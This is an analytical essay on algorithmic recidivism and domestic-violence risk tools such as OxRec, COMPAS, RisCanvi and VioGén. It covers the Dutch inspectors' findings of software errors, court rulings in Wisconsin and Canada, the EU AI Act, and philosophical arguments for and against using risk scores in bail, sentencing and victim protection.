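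Dutch probation staff advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders. They interview the person, review nine areas of their life, such as housing, money and attitude, and then answer 13 questions for OxRec. The questions cover sex, age, length of detention, current and earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health. In 2023 and 2024 staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

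Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. In the formula for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The developers found these weights with Cox regression, which estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the rate of reoffending. A Cox model multiplies the rate by *e* to the power of the total. A woman's rate is therefore about a quarter of that of a man whose other answers are the same, and drug misuse raises the rate by about half. The software converts the result into a percentage chance of reoffending within one year and within two.

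According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a two-year chance of any new offence counts as low below 30% and high from 50%. For violence the cut-offs are 10% and 30%, so a 35% chance is medium for any new offence but high for violence. The result goes into an appendix to the advice, which the suspect, the prosecutor and the judge all receive. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

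### Three faults in the software

The inspectors read the source code, its version history and the design document, and found three faults that had been there since 2018.

- The software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else. Prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people received the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them.
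- In the calculation for any new offence, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores too low.

The wrong drug weight had little effect by itself. If a man's risk would be 30% without a drug problem, having one raises it to about 47% with the correct weight and about 45% with the wrong one, and both are medium risk. The error changes the risk level only for people close to a cut-off, so the swap was much more serious.

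The swap also hid the six-month fault, so correcting only the swap would give people with short detentions the wrong formula for the first time. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the government's response, reports that the probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025. It describes the six-month fault in a footnote but does not say whether the service has repaired that too.

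### How many ratings were wrong

The inspectors tested the Dutch software on every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million, rather than on real cases. For each combination, they compared the software's result with the one the developers' model should have given.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk level | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Level too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
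| Level too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage too low, whatever the level | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

Some of the percentages for any new offence were wrong by more than 15 percentage points. The errors for violence were smaller because the violence formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less.

The 21% figure is the share of combinations with a wrong rating, but ministers and members of parliament have since repeated it as if it were the share of suspects and offenders. A combination that describes one person counts as much as one that describes thousands. Three of the four lengths of detention that staff can choose describe people held for at least six months, whose scores the swap lowered. Such prisoners probably make up a much smaller share of real cases than of combinations. If so, overestimates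 were more common in practice than in the table, and the claim that most errors were underestimates may be wrong for the people staff assessed.

The 21% figure also covers more than software faults. The original Swedish model asked about migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version leaves out both, and the simulation counts these omissions as errors. Dutch officials left out migration background because scoring people on their origin would breach the constitution's ban on discrimination, so part of the 21% comes from omitting a factor they could not lawfully have scored.

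### Swedish prisoners, Dutch suspects

The developers derived the weights from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch staff applied them to people on probation and to suspects who had not been convicted. In 2018 the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They lowered all the risk estimates in the same way but kept the Swedish weights. The AUC was 0.68 for the Dutch group, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

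The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they had paid work for at least four hours a month, whereas Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children. A weight that measured the effect of paid work is therefore applied to a broader category.

The two missing facts, severe mental illness and migration background, cause a different problem. The software assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness, so it understates the risk for everyone who does. It gives each person 30.75% of the weight for migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. This keeps the average right but makes each individual's score wrong, at least by the standard of the original model.

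Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid argues that the service should have refitted all the weights without the missing facts. That would improve the predictions, but it could make the tool less fair. If migration background predicts recorded reoffending and the model can't use it, a new regression will shift some of its effect onto correlated facts such as neighbourhood. Keeping the old weights and giving everyone the same average avoids this. The better reason to refit is that the weights are old and come from another country.

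The use of the neighbourhood score and income was already in dispute. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, since some areas have many residents with a migration background. The probation service replied that the tool has no question about ethnicity, and the minister said the score measured social and economic status. Neither reply addresses indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral factor disadvantages one group more than others.

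The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public watchdog, regards the neighbourhood score and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the tool and there is no reasonable alternative. The probation service has said, as reassurance, that the neighbourhood score changes the percentages by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect suggests that the tool could do without the score. Nobody had measured the effect of dropping income. The state secretary for justice has since told parliament that the service will remove a fact only if it makes an unjustified distinction, according to *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026).

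### The coin toss

The tool's defenders say that it only supports a professional, who makes the final assessment. Official training material did tell staff that they could depart from the score. But speakers on a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. For cases where OxRec gives a low rating and the officer thinks the risk is medium, the speakers suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two below the cut-off, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly.

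The software showed staff the OxRec result and then immediately asked for their own conclusion. It didn't show them which answers had raised the score. The five officers who spoke to the inspectors gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate. Some said it could settle doubtful cases, though others said they still had to justify their assessment in full. Staff chose the same risk level as the tool in 78% of cases, but that figure can't show how often the tool changed their minds.

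The podcast's advice would have been questionable even if the software had worked. Research suggests that a formula predicts reoffending better than unaided judgement, but an officer who has met a man with psychosis knows something important that OxRec doesn't include. To use that knowledge well, the officer has to know that the tool leaves it out.

### The pause and the missing recalculation

The inspectors told the probation organisations and the ministry about their first findings in mid-2025. The organisations stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, when the report came out. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary says that pausing earlier was not considered responsible because staff first needed new working arrangements.

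Staff still assess the risk of reoffending, but they now rely on structured judgement and a check by a colleague. The three tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences remain in use. The organisations intend to bring OxRec back after they have verified all the software, examined the disputed facts and completed the data protection assessment that the law required from the start. According to the Algorithm Register, OxRec was "in development" in February 2026 and researchers were testing it on Dutch data again. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in the autumn.

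The government says nobody can establish whether the faults changed any advice or sentence, because officers always added their own judgement, which nobody can reconstruct. It also says it knows of no case in which someone provably received a heavier sentence because of the tool. Even if both statements are true, the service may still be able to check whose risk level was wrong. The inspectors say it could have retrained OxRec on the data it has collected since 2018, which implies that it kept the answers. It could run those answers through the correct formula, find everyone whose risk level changes, and tell those who are still in prison or under supervision. Their lawyers could then ask a court whether the old rating had mattered.

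### Loomis and the secret formula

People can dispute the facts entered into a tool, the calculation, whether the tool works for people like them, or what an official did with the result. Anyone with the 13 answers used by OxRec could have found its error, because the developers had published the formula. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not check his score this way because the formula was secret.

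In 2013 prosecutors charged Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it.

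Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process. The tool's owner, then called Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could correct any mistakes in the answers in his report because he had seen the questions and answers, and the answers came from public records and his own statements. But OxRec produced wrong scores from correct answers, an error that a defendant could not have found by checking the answers alone.

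The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. They may consider the score when deciding, for example, whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

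- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates minority offenders high risk disproportionately;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no study had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
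- its designers did not intend it for sentencing, but for decisions by prison and probation staff.

These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the judges who heard the appeal, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem in the case. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

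A risk tool's formula does not have to be secret. The PSA's owners publish every weight, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a score by hand. Where a company has a commercial interest in its formula, a court could let the defence's expert examine it under a confidentiality order, as courts do with other trade secrets. Even full disclosure helps only defendants whose lawyers have the time and skill to use it.

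### Ewert and the duty to test

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, objected to prison staff assessing him with five psychological and statistical tools, including the sexual offence scale Static-99, that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect his security level and his chances of parole.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly in favour of Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner who had challenged the use of risk tools on Indigenous offenders. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. By seven votes to two, the court held that this duty covers the results of risk tools. The majority found that the service had breached the duty because it had known since 2000 of concerns about the tools' accuracy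 for Indigenous offenders and had kept using them without checking their validity. The dissenting judges thought that the duty concerned keeping accurate records, not the validity of tests.

Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. A single prisoner could hardly show that a tool misjudges Indigenous prisoners, because that requires records on hundreds of them. The ruling puts the burden on the prison service, which holds those records. The court rejected his constitutional claims, however, and although it declared that the service had broken the law, it did not cancel any decision about him or order the service to stop using the tools.

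A similar duty would matter in the Netherlands, where probation staff use a later version of Static-99. The only Dutch test of that version used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not examine calibration. The inspectors found no sign that anyone had tested the two companion tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on Dutch offenders.

### False entries in OASys

Prisoners in England and Wales who object to OASys often complain about the information in their files rather than the formula. Statewatch has published accounts from prisoners who say that their files contain false statements, which staff copy from one assessment to the next. A prisoner may find an allegation that no court upheld, or a description of the offence that differs from the one on which he was sentenced.

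Such an entry can affect both parts of OASys. It changes the percentage if it alters an answer that staff score, and it can raise the officer's rating of serious harm if it makes the man look more dangerous. The Parole Board also reads the file, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court held in *Pearce* that the Board may take account of unproven allegations. A prisoner who can't get one removed may therefore have to answer it at every hearing.

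Prisoners can use the internal complaints system, and data protection law gives them a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. These routes work best for plain facts such as the date of a conviction. "He shows little remorse" is an opinion, and staff can reply that the record accurately states what the officer thought. If a prisoner keeps disputing the file, an assessor may read this as denial and score his attitude accordingly. Adding a note beside the entry with the prisoner's version and the source of the allegation would take little work and let a parole panel judge for itself.

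### VioGén from the outside

When a tool is used to protect victims, the person with the most reason to challenge a score is usually a woman whose rating is too low. In Spain, she often doesn't know her rating, and she can't recalculate it because the Interior Ministry has not published the weights. She can give the police more information or ask a judge for protection, but she can't show that the formula gave her answers too little weight.

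Outside experts are not much better placed to check the scores. Eticas had neither the code nor the case data for its audit, so it relied on interviews, public documents and court records of killings. British researchers could measure how badly officers' DASH grades predicted violence only because police forces gave them tens of thousands of case records that included the outcomes. Spain's Interior Ministry could share similar records under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing anything about individual women.

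Officers fill in the form mainly from the woman's account and the records, which weakens one argument for keeping the weights secret, that a violent man who knows them could shape his story to lower the score. The Basque designers of the EPV-R also published all its weights. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court weakened the general case for secrecy by ordering the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of a program that decides who qualifies for an electricity discount. The ruling may not extend to VioGén, because police software raises security objections that a discount scheme doesn't.

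After a killing, the family can sue the state. The 2020 ruling against the Interior Ministry concerned what Guardia Civil officers failed to do, so it did not settle cases where the formula is at fault. If officers asked every question, recorded the answers correctly and followed a rating that was wrongly low, the family would need to show that the formula was defective, which is hard to do without seeing it.

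### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

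Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thinks OxRec looks at first sight like a banned system, since it predicts offending from a profile. It escapes the ban because an officer makes the final assessment using other information too. The exemption therefore depends on the officer's independence, which the coin-toss podcast calls into question. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted a related rule strictly in 2023, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Lawyers could make the same argument about a risk score that an officer usually copies.

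Tools outside the ban can still count as high-risk. That category includes AI that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and AI that rates the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. The organisations that supply and use these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, test accuracy and arrange human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. Police will register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database, so the Act alone will not produce anything like the Dutch register.

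An amendment in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Public authorities have longer for systems already in use. The inspectors, writing before the amendment, gave the deadline for OxRec as 2 August 2030. An older system loses this extra time if its owner significantly changes the design after the main duties begin, so a police force with an outdated tool could have a reason to delay rebuilding it.

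All of this applies only to AI systems, and the Dutch probation service decided that OxRec was not one because it doesn't keep learning from new cases. The inspectors reject that reason. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after it comes into use, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. Adaptation is optional under this definition, so a fixed formula can qualify. They argue that OxRec also infers, because a computer used supervised machine learning to set its weights from data on prisoners whose later offending was known. They don't count the three sexual offence tools as AI, because people devised the points.

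The inspectors are right about adaptation, but their argument about inference is weaker. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission also excluded some systems that use long-established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, and do no more than basic data processing. Cox regression is closely related to those methods, and the inspectors don't discuss the passage in their legal annex. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the question stays open until judges decide it.

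The inspectors' distinction also separates tools that affect people in the same way. A man with a high score faces the same consequences whether a computer fitted the weights or a psychologist chose them from a table of correlations. The distinction would also be hard to apply to VioGén, because outsiders don't know how its designers arrived at the weights.

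## Arguments for and against using the scores

Even if a police force or court verified its software, published the weights and complied with the AI Act, people would still disagree about whether it should use the scores. They disagree partly about accuracy and partly about what officials owe to the person they assess and to anyone that person might hurt.

### The case for using them

Grogger argues for police use of the scores, drawing on his research with Tom Kirchmaier and others. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about decisions in which people might discriminate, such as hiring and bail.

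1. Officials who decide whom to protect or release have to rely on some prediction.
2. Formulas make fewer errors than unaided officers and judges.
3. Investigators can inspect and correct a formula more easily than a person's judgement.
4. Officials should therefore use scores to inform these decisions.

The need to predict is much clearer for protection and bail than for sentencing. A judge can sentence a thief for the theft alone. At a bail hearing there is no conviction to punish, so the main question is what the defendant may do next. Police can offer the same phone call to every woman who reports violence, but a force that can guard only 300 women has to choose among thousands.

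Whether formulas make fewer errors than people depends on the formula. Starr's *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014) reviewed the research and found that few comparisons concerned reoffending, that those few had mixed results, and that most of the formulas looked little like the tools courts use. Later evidence is also divided. Judges in Wisconsin made fewer errors than the PSA, but most judges in another American bail system did worse than an algorithm. Grogger accepts that theory can't settle the question, because officers know things that a formula doesn't but also react to irrelevant facts and weigh relevant ones inconsistently. He argues that the evidence on police is clear, and the Manchester results support him.

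Some people object that an algorithm's mistakes will lead to deaths. Grogger replies that every system makes mistakes, that each one is tragic, and that the goal should be to make as few as possible. This reply doesn't address the problem of scale, which the law professor Mayson raises in *Bias In, Bias Out*. A faulty formula can produce wrong scores across a whole country, as OxRec did, while a bad judge affects only the people in one courtroom. But fixing the formula once corrects every later score.

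Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination is easier to prove in a formula than in a person, who may lie or may not know why they decided as they did. Even without understanding the code, an investigator can check which data the designers used and which outcome they chose to predict, then change one fact about a defendant and see whether the score changes.

Outsiders can do very little of this when the owner keeps the formula and data secret, as with VioGén. Kleinberg and colleagues concede this and want the law to make designers store the training data and every other component for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The case of OxRec showed that even a public formula offers little protection unless someone has a duty to check it.

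### Judging people by what others did

Starr's main argument concerns prison sentences.

1. A court should treat a defendant as an individual and sentence him for his own conduct.
2. Many risk tools raise or lower a defendant's score because of how other people of the same age, sex, employment status or neighbourhood behaved.
3. Courts should therefore not use these tools to decide whether, or for how long, someone goes to prison.

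Starr objects to using demographic, social and family characteristics in risk scores, but not to using criminal records. She describes a Missouri tool on which a 20-year-old who left high school early and has no job loses six points for those facts alone. Even with no criminal history and a minor offence, that person cannot be rated better than "average" risk. She thinks such scoring is unconstitutional as well as unfair. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the state argued that a man who had lost his job was more likely to offend, and the US Supreme Court refused to let it treat his poverty as evidence of his individual risk.

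Defenders of the tools answer that judges have never sentenced for past conduct alone, because they also try to prevent crime. On one common view, blame sets the limits of a sentence and risk may influence the choice within them. Starr accepts that judges already predict, but thinks a score leads them to give prediction more weight. She gave people two fictional cases involving slightly different versions of the same crime, and showed half of them risk scores as well. Those who saw the scores gave the longer sentence to the riskier defendant, while those who didn't gave it to the other defendant, who was more to blame on the facts. She calls the result tentative. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky seemed to rely on scores less over time, so the effect may fade in practice.

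Judging a person also seems to require generalising. A judge who thinks a remorseful man is less dangerous is relying on experience of other remorseful men. Starr replies that a judge can ask what a fact means in that particular case. An unemployed man may be applying for jobs every day, but the tool gives him the same points as a man who has stopped looking.

A compromise would be to use scores only to shorten sentences. Starr doubts that judges could forget a high score, and expects some to set a longer initial sentence if they know that a low score will reduce it later. The Missouri example also shows who would miss out on the leniency. Rejecting the compromise would keep some low-risk people in prison who could safely leave, and Starr would rather identify them by their conduct.

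Her argument is persuasive against using poverty as a factor in sentencing. It is weaker against the PSA, which uses only age, the current charge and the person's record. It hardly applies to police who use a score to decide which streets to patrol, because a patrol doesn't punish anyone.

### From a group's frequency to one person

Starr also argues that scores give only imprecise information about any individual. The psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues made an influential version of this objection in 2007, using results from the VRAG, a violence prediction tool that sorts offenders into nine categories. For the fifth category, they calculated that the group's true rate of new violence was probably between 27% and 44%, but that a single member's risk could be anywhere from 3% to 91%. They concluded that scores for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

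*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) shows that Hart and colleagues got this range by misusing a formula. The formula estimates how far the rate in a sample may be from the true rate, and the range widens as the sample shrinks. Hart and colleagues kept the group's rate, about 35%, but set the sample size to one. A sample of one person can only have a rate of 0% or 100%, so the result doesn't measure anyone's risk.

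A more serious difficulty is that a group's rate of new violence doesn't show each member's risk. If 60% of a group commit new violence, every member may have had a 60% chance of doing so, or 60% may have been certain to do it and the rest certain not to. Records that follow each person once look the same in both cases. Researchers could tell the difference only by observing the same people over several periods to see whether some always reoffended and others never did, which courts can't do before deciding.

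A policymaker can use the group's rate without knowing which explanation is true, because detaining 100 people from this group would prevent violence by about 60 and detain about 40 needlessly either way. The explanation matters more to the 40. If they were always harmless, something set them apart and nobody found it, but if everyone's risk was 60%, no investigation could have identified them.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes a "groupist" understanding of probability, in which a probability belongs to a group, from an "individualist" one, in which it belongs to a single case. A risk tool produces a group probability, but a judge can easily read it as an individual one. Telling the judge that "60 of every 100 people with this score were violent again" is more accurate than saying that this man has a 60% risk. It also lets his lawyer argue that he differs from the others.

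### Equally accurate models, different ratings

A person's score also depends on which formula the designers chose, and several formulas may fit the same records about equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how much this choice matters for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions.

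Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. They defined recidivists as people who committed a crime within five years of release and went back to prison for it. They built simple points scales from the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom were recidivists. Their software then found 78 scales whose error was within one percentage point of the best scale's and whose mistakes were spread about as evenly across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

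The 78 scales often weighted the same facts very differently, but two chosen at random gave a person the same rating 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. For the other 30%, roughly 560 people, the rating depended on the scale. Two random scales disagreed on these people about three times in ten, as they would if 64 scales rated someone one way and 14 the other. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

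Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 scales assigns, on the principle that courts should resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. The table compares this rule with RisCanvi and with the average result of ten scales built before the search for fairer ones.

| | Non-recidivists rated as recidivists | Recidivists missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
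| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| Single scale | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% |
| Lowest of 78 | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% |

The rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than a single scale did, but missed about 77 more recidivists. It was no more accurate than predicting that nobody would reoffend, which would have been right 71% of the time. Part of its advantage over a single scale comes from the training data, in which 55% of people were recidivists, compared with 29% in the test data. Scales built on such data flag too many people, so any stricter rule would have helped, and a higher cut-off on one scale might have done as well.

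The principle behind the rule matters more than these results. A prisoner who loses parole because of a rating that would change under an equally good formula has a fair complaint. Judges are arbitrary in a similar way, since one may release a defendant whom another would jail. But an agency can count the disagreements between formulas before it adopts one. Singh and Castillo studied only points scales in one prison system, and earlier studies of other data, including the COMPAS data, found more disagreement.

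### Repeating unequal policing

Mayson makes an argument about the records that every formula depends on.

1. Every prediction, whether by a formula or a person, assumes that the future will resemble the past.
2. American arrest and crime records show large racial differences, partly because of unequal policing.
3. Predictions from these records will therefore rate Black people as riskier on average, and officials who restrict people rated high risk will repeat the inequality.

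In 2018 more than 100 civil rights organisations declared that courts should not use risk tools before trial. Mayson does not conclude that courts should abandon scores. She replies that judges look at the same criminal records and add biases of their own, so the disparity would remain without the scores. She accepts that the evidence on accuracy is not conclusive, and warns that adding a score to a judge's own prediction could compound the disparities of both.

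One objection is that designers choose which part of the past to project into the future, and could predict convictions for serious violence instead of any arrest. Mayson agrees, and also thinks that if no fair records of serious crime exist, officials have no basis for predicting it and shouldn't predict something easier to measure instead.

Where groups really differ in rates of serious violence, Mayson would keep the prediction accurate and change the response to it. Because risk largely results from disadvantage, locking up people with high scores adds to the disadvantage that made them risky. Her default response would be support, such as help with housing, work, treatment or restoring a suspended driving licence.

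In "focused deterrence", police offer help to the few people most likely to be involved in violence and threaten them with punishment if they offend. Mayson concedes that the help tends to disappear in practice, which is the most damaging objection to her proposal. Other critics would call the proposal naive about danger, but she makes an exception that lets officials restrain or even detain someone who poses an acute threat to an identifiable person. This exception covers the most dangerous domestic violence cases.

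### Changing risk instead of predicting it

Mayson notes that there is little evidence on what reduces an individual's risk. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) focus their criticism on this lack of evidence.

1. Officials should assess people in order to reduce crime, not just to forecast it.
2. A fact can predict crime without causing it, so a score doesn't show what to change.
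3. Agencies should therefore put their effort into testing which interventions work.

A predictor can be misleading if it doesn't cause the outcome it predicts. For example, heavy policing leads to more arrests and also makes people resent the police, so resentment predicts arrest. If a probation service sent resentful people to therapy, their arrests wouldn't fall, because the patrols would still be there.

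An officer has to decide tonight, and a trial of a protective measure takes years. Barabas and colleagues answer that a bail decision is already an intervention, so the useful question is which conditions of release would help the defendant. That is right, but decision-makers still need to know who is in danger. If a measure halves the risk of attack, giving it to 100 women with a 30% risk prevents 15 attacks, while giving it to 100 with a 5% risk prevents two or three. Prediction would matter less if the measure worked best for women at moderate risk, and only research on its effects could show whether it does.

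Trials can also mean withholding help, which the Oklahoma researchers refused to do. Barabas and colleagues point to medicine, where regulators require trials of new drugs and ethics boards oversee them. They cite a survey in which only 16% of evaluations of American criminal justice programmes used random assignment. They would still use machine learning to find strong predictors of crime and so suggest ideas for trials. They therefore give researchers a reason to change what they estimate, but they don't show that a police force should stop ranking cases in the meantime.

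### A perfect predictor of crime

If software could perfectly identify everyone who would commit a violent crime without official intervention, the disputes about error rates and about choosing between 78 models would end, because there would be no errors to distribute.

Starr's objection would still apply, because a man convicted of theft has not committed the assault that the software predicts, and a longer sentence for the theft would punish him for that assault in advance. Mayson similarly argues that risk, unlike blame, cannot justify punishment and can justify only the least burdensome measures that prevent harm.

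Even a perfect prediction of reoffending doesn't show how a judge's decision would change the risk. Starr makes this point about sentencing, and Imai and colleagues make it about bail. Suppose a man is certain to attack his former partner on Friday unless someone intervenes. If a visit from an officer would stop him, a year in jail is excessive. If he would wait until his release, a year in jail only postpones the attack. The police would have an overwhelming reason to act before Friday, but they would still have to find out which intervention would work.

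### A refuge place or a jail cell

Suppose 100 couples each have a score that correctly implies a 20% chance that the man will attack the woman again. Officials could use the scores to offer the women places in a refuge or to deny the men bail. Either way, about 80 of the 100 responses would be unnecessary.

If the score leads to an offer of refuge, 80 women receive an offer they didn't need and can refuse, but if it leads to jail, 80 men lose their liberty for attacks they would not have committed. The score's accuracy and racial gaps are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether using it is acceptable.

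Singh and Castillo's rule gives people the lowest risk rating that any equally good formula would give them, but they defend it only for decisions that burden the person assessed. The reverse rule would suit a woman seeking help, because she would get the highest of those ratings. It would also flag more women, so the police would have to give each of them less protection.

In domestic violence cases, however, helping the woman is hard to separate from restricting the man. A woman who moves to a refuge may lose her home, her job and her children's school places, although the danger comes from him. Letting her stay at home safely usually means restricting him, with an order to keep away, an electronic tag or an arrest. If police give her the highest rating because they are unsure of the risk, and that rating leads to restrictions on him, they have resolved their doubt against him.

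Police can reduce this conflict by using the score to decide which woman to call first and which investigation gets more detectives, while charges and court orders depend on evidence of what the man did. In Manchester, charges reduced repeat violence and a high risk grade by itself had no measurable effect, so this division also fits the best evidence on what protects victims. A guilty man with a high score is still more likely to face charges than an equally guilty man with a low one, but he faces them for his own conduct, as Starr asks.

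### A lottery in place of a weak score

If a score is hardly better than chance, officials could draw lots instead. Mayson notes that the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued for random selection as a guiding principle of law enforcement. One of his reasons is a "ratchet effect", in which the unequal impact of predictions on Black communities grows over time. Random selection avoids this effect because past results don't influence who is selected next.

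In the Manchester test sample, randomly selecting as many cases as the officers graded high would have found about 163 of those that led to serious violence. The officers did only somewhat better, finding about 52 more, while the model built on police records found about 290 more.

Hardly anyone would accept a court that drew lots at bail hearings to decide whom to jail, because a defendant is owed a reason that concerns him. A score that predicts barely better than chance is not much better as a reason than a lottery draw, so courts should hesitate to jail people on the basis of one.

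Lotteries make more sense for allocating scarce help. A police force with too few places on a protection scheme could give them first to the women at clearly the highest risk, then draw lots among those close to the cut-off, where equally good models disagree most. Nobody would then lose a place over a meaningless one-point difference. The force could later ask the women who won and lost the draw whether they had been attacked again, which would provide the randomised comparison that Barabas and colleagues want. Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike random decisions, and a woman who lost the draw and was then attacked would have good reason to. But a strict cut-off would also have denied her a place if her score had fallen one point short.
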